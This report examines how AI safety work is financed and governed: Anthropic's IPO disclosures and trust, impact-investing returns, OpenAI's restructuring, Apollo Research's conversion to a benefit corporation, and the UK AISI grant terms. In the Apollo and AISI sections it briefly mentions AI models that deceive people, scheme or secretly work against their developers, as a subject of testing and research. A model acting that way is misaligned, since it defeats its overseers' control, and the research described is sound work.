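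Anthropic's prospectus discloses some of the dangers, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the prospectus of its rival SpaceX. The finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies selling shares to the public commonly list every risk they can think of, so the length alone proves little. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic "is asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that AI's abilities could outpace safety.

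Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. The filing's focus on investors is understandable, because a prospectus exists to tell them what could happen to their money. But it also shows the limits of relying on investors for safety. They learn that an AI disaster could lead to a public backlash and "adversely affect our business", and they would have no financial reason to object to a disaster that didn't affect the business.

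Anthropic's record shows that founders who care about safety can still drop an important promise, but not how often this happens. If each of ten prominent safety companies had an independent 20 per cent chance of drifting far from its safety goals, there would be an 89 per cent chance that at least one did, and people would talk about that one most. Anthropic is also unusual among safety companies because it builds frontier models. Gray Swan and Goodfire face their own commercial pressures, but they have no frontier model of their own to pause.

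Measuring drift properly would require listing all the safety companies founded in a given year, recording what each had promised, and checking five years later whether it had kept those promises. The study should also cover nonprofits, since OpenAI began as one. Until such a study exists, it's reasonable to be suspicious of a safety company's promises but not to assume that it will break them.

### What investors have given up in other fields

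Impact investors look for a measurable social or environmental benefit as well as a financial return. They were doing this long before AI safety funds existed, so economists can compare their returns with those of ordinary investors.

In *Impact investing*, Barber, Morse and Yasuda (2021) studied 4,659 venture and growth funds started between 1995 and 2014, using data from Preqin, a financial data company. They found 323 candidate impact funds through news searches, lists of impact funds and a search for funds that invest mainly in very poor countries. They then read each fund's description of itself and kept the 159 that stated a social goal alongside a financial one.

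The table shows each group's internal rate of return, the yearly growth rate that would turn the money investors contributed into the money they got back, given the dates of the payments.

| | Ordinary funds | Impact funds |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 11.6% | 3.7% |
| Median return | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Funds with a known return | 1,207 of 4,500 | 76 of 159 |

The average returns of ordinary and impact funds differ by 7.9 percentage points, but the medians differ by only about one point. A few very successful funds explain much of the gap in averages. Among the ordinary funds started in the late 1990s, 22 earned more than 100 per cent a year during the internet boom, while only 14 of the 159 impact funds were started in those years.

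Barber and colleagues therefore controlled for each fund's starting year, size, industry and region, and for how many funds its managers had raised before. The gap fell to 4.7 points, with a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 9 points.

A gap of 4.7 percentage points in annual growth makes a large difference over the life of a fund. After ten years, the hypothetical $30 million fund would return $90 million to its partners if it grew by 11.6 per cent a year, but about $58 million if it grew by 6.9 per cent.

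Low returns don't prove that investors chose to make a sacrifice, since they might have expected more and been disappointed. To find out, Barber and colleagues looked at about 24,000 decisions to invest in a fund, along with the other funds that each investor could have chosen that year. In simplified form, their model gives each fund a score:

score = b × expected return + d × impact + other factors

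Here "impact" is 1 for an impact fund and 0 for any other fund, and a higher score makes an investor more likely to choose the fund. b measures how strongly investors respond to expected return, and d measures the extra appeal of an impact fund. Investors behave as if they would give up d/b points of return for impact. If an extra point of return adds 2 to the score and being an impact fund adds 6, investors would accept a return 3 points lower from an impact fund.

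The estimates were between 2.5 and 3.7 percentage points. They depend on assumptions about the returns investors expected, which the researchers had to predict from the past performance of funds, including earlier funds run by the same managers. But they suggest that many investors knew they were accepting lower returns.

Foundations and development organisations were willing to give up between 3.4 and 6.2 percentage points of return, while investors under laws that restrict investing for non-financial reasons, such as US company pension funds, were willing to give up less. A safety fund that wants concessionary capital should probably ask foundations first. Investors also seemed more willing to give up returns for the environment or poverty relief than for small businesses or social infrastructure, though Barber and colleagues call this finding preliminary. If it holds up, a safety fund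 may find it easier to raise concessionary capital for work that obviously benefits everyone than for business security tools.

Part of the gap may reflect lower risk. In *The risk and return of impact investing funds*, Jeffers, Lyu and Posenau (2024) found that impact funds move less with the stock market than comparable private funds do. Their data cover 94 funds, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Private market impact fund performance akin to venture capital* (2024). Investors normally want a higher return for taking more market risk. If they expect shares to earn 5 percentage points a year more than safe assets, they should want 10 points more from a fund that swings twice as much as the market, but only 6 from one that swings 1.2 times as much. The four-point difference would compensate them for the extra risk.

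After adjusting for market risk, Jeffers and colleagues found that impact funds did worse than the public stock market but no worse than comparable private funds. Barber and colleagues had checked whether impact funds were less risky and found similar losses. The two papers could both be right, because Barber and colleagues compared how widely returns vary, not how closely they follow the market.

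Neither paper gives a good forecast for AI safety funds. In Barber and colleagues' sample, almost a quarter of impact funds invested in Africa, and only 6 per cent focused on information technology, compared with 45 per cent of ordinary funds. Safety funds mostly buy shares in AI companies during an AI boom. They could easily earn more than the impact funds of 1995 to 2014, but they would probably all lose a lot if the boom ended, so the lower market risk of impact funds is unlikely to carry over to them.

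### When an investment makes a difference

A fund can earn a low return because it supports good work that nobody else would pay for, or because its managers are bad at choosing companies. The Stanford Social Innovation Review article defines additionality so that an investor makes a financial difference if a company gets more capital, or cheaper capital, than it otherwise would. Concessionary capital almost always passes this test if the company can put the money to use. But the company must also do some good with the money, and a subsidy can keep an inefficient company alive or drive out a better one.

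Investors who want a full market return have to explain why other investors missed the opportunity. Sometimes they can, because they know the founders better or because the deal is too small to justify a large fund's legal and research costs. But if an environmentally minded investor invests in a clean technology fund that ordinary investors would have filled, the fund raises no extra money.

Suppose a safety fund has $1 million and two companies to choose from. The first is raising $5 million, and ordinary investors have already offered $7 million. If the safety fund gets a place, another investor gets $1 million less, and the company still has $5 million. Ordinary investors have all refused the second company, which needs $1 million to build its product. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

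| | Popular company | Refused company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the fund's stake later | $2.5 million | $1.2 million |
| Harm the company would prevent on average, if funded | $20 million | $8 million |
| Chance that it gets the money anyway | 95% | 10% |
| Harm prevented because of the safety fund | $1 million | $7.2 million |

The company that is popular with investors is the better business and is better for safety. But the fund makes much more difference by investing in the company that other investors refused. That choice prevents an extra $6.2 million of harm and gives up $1.3 million in expected returns.

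The fund's partners could instead invest in the popular company and donate the extra $1.3 million when they sell. This would be better if each donated dollar prevented more than about $4.80 of harm. But venture funds pay out slowly, and the partners might change their minds about donating.

The example also assumes that the refused company has some merit. Ordinary investors often refuse companies because their products don't work, and a safety fund that backed one of these would lose its money without reducing any risk. But investors sometimes refuse companies for bad reasons. *Impact Investing in Disadvantaged Urban Areas* examines loans to businesses in French banlieues, poor suburbs whose businesses tend to face discrimination from ordinary lenders. The loans improved these businesses' finances more than similar loans did for businesses elsewhere, and created more local jobs. An AI safety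 fund that understands a technical field better than other investors might also find good companies that they have wrongly refused, and might not have to accept a lower return.

Impact investors in general seem to find fewer companies that need their money than they hope. Cole, Jeng and colleagues (2023) found in *What Do Impact Investors Do Differently?* that impact investors are more patient, take more risk and put more money into new industries and disadvantaged areas, but found only limited evidence that they fund companies that ordinary investors would not. Breitenfellner and Gohm (2025) relay a similar criticism, that many investors enjoy the "warm glow" of doing good while putting money into profitable markets that would have attracted it anyway.

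Cole and colleagues concluded that only about 12 per cent of the 277 impact investors they studied were adding to what the market would fund anyway. According to Rittenberg, writing for SSTI, an organisation whose members include some impact investors, the researchers assumed that a funding round didn't need impact investors if at least one ordinary investor took part. That was the case in 60 per cent of the rounds that impact investors joined.

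This assumption is too strict. If ordinary investors offer a company $4 million of the $5 million it needs, an impact investor's last $1 million may decide whether the round happens. The 12 per cent is also a share of investors, not deals, and no ordinary investor took part in the other 40 per cent of rounds. Rittenberg adds that the method gives impact investors little credit for leading others to a good company. SSTI has an interest in defending such investors, but the criticisms are reasonable. The result is still a reason not to assume that a fund adds something because it says it wants to.

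Choi, who works in impact investing, thinks the additionality of each deal is the wrong focus, and finds it more compelling to ask how investors can bring about change as broadly and quickly as possible. A safety fund might defend joining a popular funding round on these grounds, since a few very profitable safety companies could draw many ordinary investors into the field. That could be valuable, but ordinary investors could produce those profitable examples without the fund's help. Success would also mostly draw money to the kinds of safety work that already sell.

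An investor can also help without adding any capital. *Can Sustainable Investing Save the World?* (Kölbel, Heeb and colleagues, 2020) reviewed research on how investors change companies and found good evidence that shareholders can do so by pressing managers to act differently, but only partial evidence that they can do so by choosing where to invest. For example, the impact investor Acumen Fund got a seat on the board of Dial 1298, an ambulance company in India, and pushed for changes that led more of the poorest residents to use the service, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review article. A safety fund with 1 per cent of a company, however, is unlikely to get a board seat.

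Impact-backed companies do sometimes behave differently from others. In *Impact Investing and Worker Outcomes*, Lerner, Lithell and Phillips (2025) found that these companies hired more women, minorities and lower-paid workers after receiving funding, and gave larger shares of their pay rises to minorities and ordinary staff. The researchers take this as evidence that the investors and companies act on their social goals rather than merely advertise them. A safety fund would find it harder to produce comparable evidence, because reductions in AI risk are harder to count than hires.

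A safety fund's money also tends to make less difference as a company grows. Halcyon gave Eric Ho a career grant before Goodfire existed, when there was nothing for an ordinary investor to buy. Juniper later joined Goodfire's $150 million round. Juniper usually invests at most $1.5 million in a young company, which would have been 1 per cent of that round. This investment may make Juniper's partners a good profit, but Goodfire would almost certainly have raised the money without them. A philanthropist who joins a round like that should ask for a full market return and judge the investment mainly by what the profit can pay for later.

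## Legal structures meant to protect a safety mission from investors

Founders can try to protect a company's safety mission by writing it into the company's legal documents before taking investors' money. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done this, using structures that are rare among start-ups.

| Structure | Who holds the power | What it can stop | Who can enforce it | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
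| Public benefit corporation | The directors | Lawsuits from shareholders who wanted profit put before safety | Shareholders with a large enough stake | A shareholder vote |
| Profit cap | Nobody; it is a term of the investment | Investors gaining from very large profits | Whoever receives the excess | The company and its investors agree to remove it |
| Control by a nonprofit | The nonprofit's board | Almost any decision, because the board can replace the managers | State attorneys general | The board gives up control and no attorney general objects |
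| Trust that elects directors | The trustees | Investors choosing the whole board | The trustees, by replacing directors | Enough shareholders vote to change the trust |
| Nonprofit beside a company | Two separate boards | Investors getting donated property for free | State attorneys general | The nonprofit spends its money and closes |

### Public benefit corporations

Directors of an ordinary company in Delaware, where most US start-ups incorporate, must generally act in their shareholders' interests. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance those interests with the interests of people the company affects and with a public benefit named in its charter.

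Public benefit corporation (PBC) status lets directors put safety first but does little to force them to. If a PBC's directors delayed a model for six months to finish safety tests, and this cost $2 billion in sales, a shareholder who sued them would have to show that they were uninformed or had a conflict of interest, or that no sensible person would have approved the delay. Directors who skipped the tests and released the model would have the same protection.

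Only shareholders can sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to balance profit against its public benefit, and they need at least 2 per cent of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed. Weiss's 2026 article *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, says no such lawsuit has been reported in Delaware. A majority of shareholders can turn the company back into an ordinary one, unless its charter requires a larger majority.

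Weiss thinks that even careful directors gain little from public benefit corporation (PBC) status. An ordinary company can already spend money on safety if its directors believe that accidents and lawsuits would cost shareholders more in the long run. Courts rarely question such judgements. Venture investors also almost never sue founders, because other founders would then avoid them.

This is mostly right, but directors of an ordinary company need to be able to argue that safety will eventually be profitable. They can't argue this when the harm would fall on strangers who could never make the company pay for it. Even the scholars who consider the duty to shareholders practically unenforceable make an exception for directors who openly admit to putting others ahead of shareholders, whereas a PBC's directors can give their real reasons.

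### Profit caps

OpenAI introduced a profit cap in 2019, when it created a for-profit arm to raise money for computing power and staff. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that went to OpenAI's nonprofit parent. Later investors reportedly had lower caps, and Microsoft's was rumoured to be 20 times its first $1 billion.

Suppose the $1 million buys 1 per cent of a company worth $100 million, and later funding rounds dilute the stake to 0.5 per cent.

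| Company's value | Stake without a cap | Stake with the cap | Excess for the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5 million | $5 million | $0 |
| $8.2 billion | $41 million | $41 million | $0 |
| $20 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $0 |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | $100 million | $4.9 billion |

The cap has no effect until the company is worth more than $20 billion. Even the 41-fold success that the hypothetical $30 million fund needed falls well short of that threshold. Until then, a capped investor has as much reason as any other to push for growth, so the cap does little to make investors more careful, though it is a good way to share out an enormous fortune.

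A lower cap affects investors sooner, but it makes them avoid financial risk, which only sometimes favours safety. In an example from Weiss, an investor owns half of a company worth $100 million and can receive at most $50 million. A proposed safety feature is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million or lower it to $90 million. An investor with an uncapped half would gain $2.5 million on average. The capped investor would still get $50 million if the feature succeeded but only $45 million if it failed, an average loss of $2.5 million, and so has a financial reason to oppose it. The same investor would also have a financial reason to oppose a reckless product launch with the same odds and payoffs.

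Caps on returns are weakest against investors who want something other than a return on their shares. Suppose a cloud provider invests $1 billion under a cap of 20 times its investment, and the start-up then spends $10 billion a year on the provider's servers. If the provider keeps 30 per cent of that as profit, it earns $21 billion in seven years, more than the $20 billion the cap lets it earn from its shares. It also has a reason to want larger models trained sooner.

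Corporate investors are very common in AI. Weiss cites figures showing that funding rounds that included them accounted for 89.7 per cent of the money invested in generative AI start-ups in 2023, up to mid-October. In a survey of 79 corporate venture arms, only 11 per cent put financial returns ahead of strategic aims such as early access to technology.

### OpenAI: from capped profit to a public benefit corporation

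OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with $1 billion in pledged donations. Under the structure it adopted in 2019, the nonprofit's board controlled the for-profit arm, a limited liability company with a legal obligation to pursue the nonprofit's mission. Most of the board's members had to be people with no shares in OpenAI. Microsoft, which had reportedly committed over $13 billion by 2024, had no vote on the board.

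OpenAI's board used its power on 17 November 2023 to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Microsoft announced that Altman would lead a new AI team there, almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit, and investors considered writing off their stakes. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* notes that many of those employees held valuable shares. Five days after dismissing Altman, the board reinstated him, and three of the four directors who had supported his removal lost their seats.

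In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and give the nonprofit shares in place of control. Investors had pushed for a simpler structure. According to *The OpenAI governance transition*, a $6.6 billion funding round reportedly depended on OpenAI removing the profit cap within two years, and SoftBank made part of its $40 billion investment in April 2025 conditional on a similar change.

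That same month, a group including three Nobel laureates published *Not for Private Gain*, a letter asking the attorneys general of Delaware and California to block the plan. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was also suing to stop it. In May OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, but still planned to create the PBC and remove the caps. In September OpenAI's chair added that the nonprofit would also get a stake worth over $100 billion (Taylor, 2025, *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*).

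OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Investors hold ordinary shares that rise with the company's value, though the letter criticised OpenAI for not disclosing the details of any remaining caps. The attorneys general allowed the change after winning concessions, including that a nonprofit would stay in charge.

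The nonprofit traded its claim to everything above the caps for a fixed share of the company. For example, suppose the caps would have let investors take the first $300 billion, and the nonprofit instead accepted a quarter of the shares. These numbers are invented and ignore any stake the nonprofit already had.

| OpenAI's value | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with a quarter of the shares |
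|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $50 billion |
| $400 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $500 billion |

The exchange is good for the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well but very bad for it if OpenAI becomes enormous, which is the outcome the profit cap was designed for.

### Weiss's case against formal control

Weiss argues that votes and board seats matter less than who can withhold what a start-up needs. Venture investors pay in stages and can refuse the next payment, cloud companies control computing power, and a famous founder can threaten to leave and take the staff along. Weiss's clearest case is Altman's return to OpenAI, because the board had full legal control and still lost in five days. He also cites the partnership with Microsoft, which supplied both money and computing power. He warns that two companies are too few to prove a general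 rule, and rests his argument mainly on the theory of start-up finance.

He illustrates it with a start-up that has run out of money. Its board wants what is best for society and will release a product only if it does more good than harm. A safety feature would raise the product's value to society by 10 points, but the only investor threatens to let the company fail unless it releases the product immediately. The first three columns below follow his example. The last column adds a board that would release any profitable product at once.

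| Product's value without the feature | Result if the public-minded board can wait | Result if the investor threatens it | Result with a profit-seeking board |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | 0 (no release) | 0 (no release) | −15 |
| −5 | 5 | 0 (no release) | −5 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 5 |

The investor's threat causes harm in the second and third rows. The board in the third row isn't weak or corrupt, because a product without the feature is still better than no product.

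But the last column also contains the best reply to Weiss. Even with no money and only one investor, the public-minded board still blocks both harmful products, whereas a profit-seeking board would release them. *Not for Private Gain* similarly insisted that the nonprofit keep the power to dismiss directors and executives. OpenAI's restructuring supports this position, because the nonprofit's legal control gave the attorneys general a charity's rights to protect. If OpenAI had started as an ordinary company, they would have had no such rights to bargain over.

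Weiss accepts that formal control matters, and the disagreement is about how much. Formal control seems most useful as a veto over the worst decisions, and the veto is stronger when the company has cash and more than one supplier. A board that plans to refuse an investor one day should work on both well in advance.

Weiss has two further objections. Outside directors may be less greedy than founders but know less about the technology, so they might block a safe product because they distrust the founders' advice. Unusual structures may also scare off investors. PBCs received only 707 investments between 2013 and 2019, compared with about 50,000 venture investments overall. Some of that gap must exist because few founders chose the form, and Anthropic has had no trouble raising money as a PBC. But Weiss would answer that a typical start-up can't dictate terms to investors as Anthropic can.

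### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust has five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, although Anthropic chose the first group. The trust's special share earns no money but gave it the power to elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement.

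After Altman's dismissal, worried investors asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. He told them it could not, according to TIME. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself. It can only elect and remove directors, who could then dismiss the chief executive. This makes a sudden crisis less likely, but also the trust slower to act in an emergency.

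Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 with five classes of share, which IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other shareholders | One per share |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a single share | 50.1 per cent of the total on most matters |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes the directors who form a majority of the board |
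| N | Mostly strategic partners | None, except where the law requires |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters |

Public shareholders can't win a vote against the founders, however many shares they buy. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that the founders decide by majority how to cast their combined votes, so any four of them control those votes.

The trust does not fully control its majority on Anthropic's board. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, it elects only three directly. It nominates the seventh, but cannot appoint or remove that director without the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. Daniela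 Amodei, the company's president, sits on the committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such a committee, but exempts Anthropic because the trust controls the board. The three directors whom the trust elects on its own would need a fourth vote to replace Daniela's brother, Dario Amodei, as chief executive.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The structure now mainly protects the founders' judgement from outside investors. Whether that protects safety depends on the founders and on whether they stay. If fewer than three remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' and employees' special shares disappear. Mowshowitz expects the trust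 to run the company from then on. The board would also split into three groups with three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

Public shareholders therefore can't change Anthropic's safety policy by voting, but the listing eases the financial pressure against pausing. Spending commitments make a long pause difficult, but only $69.8 billion of them was due within a year, according to The Tech Portal. The company expected about $79 billion from the public sale and raised another $26 billion privately. With its existing cash, that covers the coming year's commitments more than three times over, before other running costs.

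Some of the new money came from Anthropic's suppliers, as Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia all took part in the private sale. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's. Google and Amazon have non-voting shares, but Anthropic needs their computing power, and they lose sales if it slows down. Employees' threats helped bring Altman back at OpenAI, and Anthropic's employees can now see the value of their shares every day.

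Dario Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Only nine months earlier, the company had dropped a promise to pause. A shareholder could try to enforce the public benefit purpose in court, and the listing lowered the stake needed to sue from 2 per cent of the company to $2 million worth of shares. But the directors would probably win if they could show that they had made an informed decision.

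### Apollo Research

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive people or secretly work against their developers, faced the same choice on a much smaller scale. It previously operated under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that handles donations for a project. In January 2026 it announced it was becoming a public benefit corporation, which lets it sell shares.

Apollo Research (2026) says it stopped being a nonprofit mainly because demand was growing and it expected to struggle to meet that demand under its old structure. It also thinks that safety for advanced AI will be a large market. A separate team now builds products, starting with tools that monitor AI coding agents. As a nonprofit, Apollo could have charged for its tests, but it could not have sold shares to pay for the product team.

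The investment firm 50Y led Apollo's first funding round, joined by Juniper, the Safe AI Fund, Macroscopic and Jan Beckers' family office. Investors offered more money than Apollo wanted, so it could probably have replaced most of any one investor's money from other sources. The excess also let Apollo choose investors who supported its mission, which may protect that mission as much as a clause in its charter would.

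Apollo Research reserves the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission before other considerations. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his AI forecasts. The board had three seats when this was announced, so mission directors would hold a third of the votes, as they would on a board of six. They can see what the company is doing, object and resign in public, but the other directors can outvote them. Apollo does not explain who can remove them, which matters as much as how many there are. It says it is working on further safeguards.

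The new company also had to get its research tools from the nonprofit. Donors had paid for that work, so giving it away would have handed part of their donations to the new investors. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property and bought it at that price. Apollo said the nonprofit's remaining money should go to work such as research on AI scheming, but it hadn't settled the details. Halcyon also pairs a nonprofit with a business, in its case a venture fund. In arrangements like these, the nonprofit has no control over the company unless a contract or shares give it some.

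Donors will still pay for some of Apollo's research and governance work, and they should check that their grants don't subsidise the product. So far Apollo has not stopped speaking out about developers. In September 2026 it argued that outside evaluators need the same access as employees, a position few developers would welcome. That is encouraging, but it came only eight months after the change.

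Luthien, another safety group, became a public benefit corporation partly because Seldon Labs' accelerator requires a for-profit company and partly because Luthien found grants too slow. Its charter allows an outside body to elect a mission director, but Luthien has postponed the appointment without setting a deadline. Its founders hold shares with seven votes each, which protect the mission only as long as the founders choose to use them that way. If every other share has one vote, the founders keep a majority until they own less than an eighth of the company.

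### What a fund can write into its own deal

A safety-focused fund can ask for protections whatever the company's legal form. An investor who leads a large round usually gets a board seat, while smaller investors may get a board observer or a right to information. A fund too small for a board seat could ask the founders to create an independent seat, as Apollo did. It could also ask for a veto over changes to the company's stated purpose. Weiss points out that ordinary company law already allows such vetoes.

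The wording of a veto that protects a safety mission determines who can waive it. Suppose a fund puts $500,000 into a $4 million round, and the veto belongs to a majority of that round's investors. The fund has an eighth of the votes, so the others can waive the veto without it. If the veto belongs to the fund by name, only the fund can waive it, but a later investor can still refuse to put in $15 million until it does. If the company has three months of cash left, the fund has to choose between waiving the veto and letting the company fail, which would also wipe out the fund's investment.

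A company could also promise to publish its safety test methods within a year, leaving out details that would help attackers. If it broke that promise, the fund would struggle to win damages, because it would have lost no money and might have gained some. The agreement should therefore let the fund ask a court to order publication, and its terms should be precise enough for a judge to apply.

Limits on selling the company are probably the hardest to keep, because venture investors get paid when someone buys their shares. A clause could require the fund's consent before a sale to a frontier developer, or require the buyer to keep the product available to competitors for five years. The clause would have to override the common "drag-along" rule, which lets a majority force smaller shareholders to join a sale.

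A company may also acquire an AI start-up's staff and technology without buying the start-up. Amazon reportedly did this with Adept, Google with Character.AI and Microsoft with Inflection, each hiring staff and paying licence fees that went to repay the start-up's investors. A sale clause should therefore also cover exclusive licences, though it cannot stop researchers from accepting better jobs.

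Of the start-up charters filed in 2022, 85 per cent followed one industry template, so unusual clauses take time and legal fees to negotiate. These clauses often end when a company lists on a stock exchange, and the fund that negotiated them may close after ten years. A fund that wants its protection to last could give its veto to a charity with no shares in the company. The charity would have no financial reason to waive the veto for a profitable sale, but it might have no money to offer if the company runs short.

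## How a government grant programme works: the UK AI Security Institute

A government grant programme has no investors to repay, so it can fund research that nobody will ever buy. It still has to account for taxpayers' money, which it does through rules about who can apply, what the grant can pay for and when the money arrives. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, has run three grant programmes, the largest of which is the Alignment Project.

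The Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million (about $20 million), according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That was a lot for the field at the time. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Coefficient Giving spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Alignment Project later grew to £27 million (about $36 million), but Coefficient's spending grew much faster.

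### What AISI wanted to fund

AISI's *Our priority research areas* covers how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try in the first place. AISI accepted theoretical and experimental work, as well as non-technical proposals that addressed these questions.

Universities, nonprofits and companies anywhere in the world could apply. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation throughout the grant. This ruled out most PhD students as lead applicants, but they could join someone else's project. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says independent researchers would usually be paired with an organisation that could receive the money for them.

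Universities and nonprofits would typically get grants, while a company might get venture investment. Under UK subsidy law, an organisation that sells goods or services could also be ineligible for a grant if it had already received more than £315,000 of this kind of support in three years. The limit depends on what an organisation does, so it could also affect a nonprofit that sells safety tests.

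### From 800 applications to 60 awards

The first application allowed up to 500 words on the problem and the applicants' approach, 500 on what they would deliver and when, and 200 on the budget. Applicants also listed up to five relevant pieces of earlier work.

AISI's research staff, called Research Sponsors, judged these applications on five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. A proposal had to pass all five. Each shortlisted team then worked with a sponsor for about four weeks on its research plan and budget.

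The sponsors could not sit on the panel that assessed the full proposals. This rule is sensible because someone who has spent a month improving a proposal will probably want it to win. The panel made recommendations, and a selection board made the final decisions. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* calls the selection board a moderation board and gives the numbers at each stage.

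| Stage | Proposals | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| First application | More than 800, from 466 institutions in 42 countries | |
| Shortlist | 101 | Less than 13% |
| Award | 60 | 59% |

The overall success rate was at most 7.5 per cent. The first stage removed about 700 proposals and the second only 41, so AISI's staff had much more influence on the result than the independent panel did. An unusual idea that the sponsors disliked would never have reached an outside expert.

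The short first form saved researchers a lot of work. If a first application takes two days and a full one another 15, applicants spent about 3,100 working days in total, compared with 13,600 if everyone had written a full application. These durations are guesses, but most of the saving comes from people who would not have received a grant anyway.

AISI planned to tell applicants its decisions in November 2025, less than four months after opening the programme. The government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, though successful applicants may have heard earlier. AISI's process is much slower than Coefficient Giving's, but a researcher who knows nobody at AISI can apply, and the criteria are public.

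### How large the awards were

In February, AISI described the £27 million as the total funding "available", which could have meant that some of it was being held for a second round. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that over £27 million had been awarded to over 60 projects in the first round.

The later description is probably right. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says its contribution would pay for more of the already vetted projects "in the current round". So at least that part of the new money was meant for the first 60 awards. The February announcements don't set aside any of the £27 million for later.

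On that reading, the average award was about £450,000. That figure may include cloud computing credits as well as cash, because Amazon Web Services promised up to £5 million in credits at the launch. If the £27 million includes the full £5 million in credits, the average cash award was about £367,000. Individual awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

### What payment in arrears means

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department, has a standard agreement for the projects it funds itself. Other members of the coalition can use their own terms. Under DSIT's agreement, the recipient pays for the work first and claims the money back each month. Claims are due by the tenth working day of the following month, and DSIT pays within 30 days of approving them.

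A hypothetical nonprofit spends £30,000 a month on its project from January and claims January's costs in mid-February. If DSIT takes two weeks to approve the claim and then its full 30 days to pay, the first payment arrives at the end of March.

| End of month | Spent so far | Received so far |
|---|---|---|
| January | £30,000 | £0 |
| February | £60,000 | £0 |
| March | £90,000 | £30,000 |
| April | £120,000 | £60,000 |

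The nonprofit needs almost £90,000 of its own money to start a project that the government has agreed to fund in full. If DSIT sends back one claim because a receipt is missing, the nonprofit needs up to £30,000 more. A university can cover this easily, but a group of five people with two months' savings may have to turn the grant down.

The group could borrow the money only with DSIT's written consent, and it would also need DSIT's approval to accept another donor's money for the same project. AISI can make one payment in advance, but only in exceptional circumstances. An advance is valuable to small organisations, and AISI could reasonably make it standard for them.

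AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* says that the programme covers all eligible costs, including salaries, computing and travel. An organisation can add 20 per cent of its labour costs for overheads such as rent and accounting without further paperwork. It can't claim for training, unexpected costs or setting up a new organisation. These rules suit an existing team with a project ready, but do little for people who want to found a research group, whom Halcyon's career grants try to help.

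DSIT reviews each project every month and can reduce, suspend or reclaim the grant if it thinks progress is unsatisfactory. Monthly milestones are easy to write for a team building a test, but harder for mathematicians, who may spend three months on a proof that fails. They may then choose milestones they know they can reach, such as a literature review or a workshop.

Either side can end the agreement with 30 working days' notice, about six weeks. If the hypothetical nonprofit has hired a researcher who is entitled to three months' notice, it would have to find about seven weeks of that person's salary elsewhere. DSIT accepts no responsibility for such costs. Payment in arrears and short notice protect taxpayers from paying for work that never happens, but partly by moving the risk to organisations less able to bear it.

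### Who owns the results

Recipients own what they create. DSIT gets a permanent, free, worldwide licence to use the results in support of other projects, and it can pass that licence on. "Use" includes publishing the material and selling products that contain it. The licence covers all material the recipient produces during the funding period, which could include work outside the project if read literally. A university may not mind, but a company that hopes to sell its methods should ask a lawyer before signing, especially since AISI does not negotiate the agreement.

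The standard terms of the grant agreement don't require publication, even though the economic case for public funding rests on everyone being able to use the results. A project's own list of deliverables can require it. AISI accepts papers, code, experiments and prototypes as deliverables, and it decides on any restrictions case by case. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a paper on how to defeat a safeguard could help attackers. But a recipient could meet the standard terms by giving AISI a report that rival developers never see, unless AISI used its licence to publish the work.

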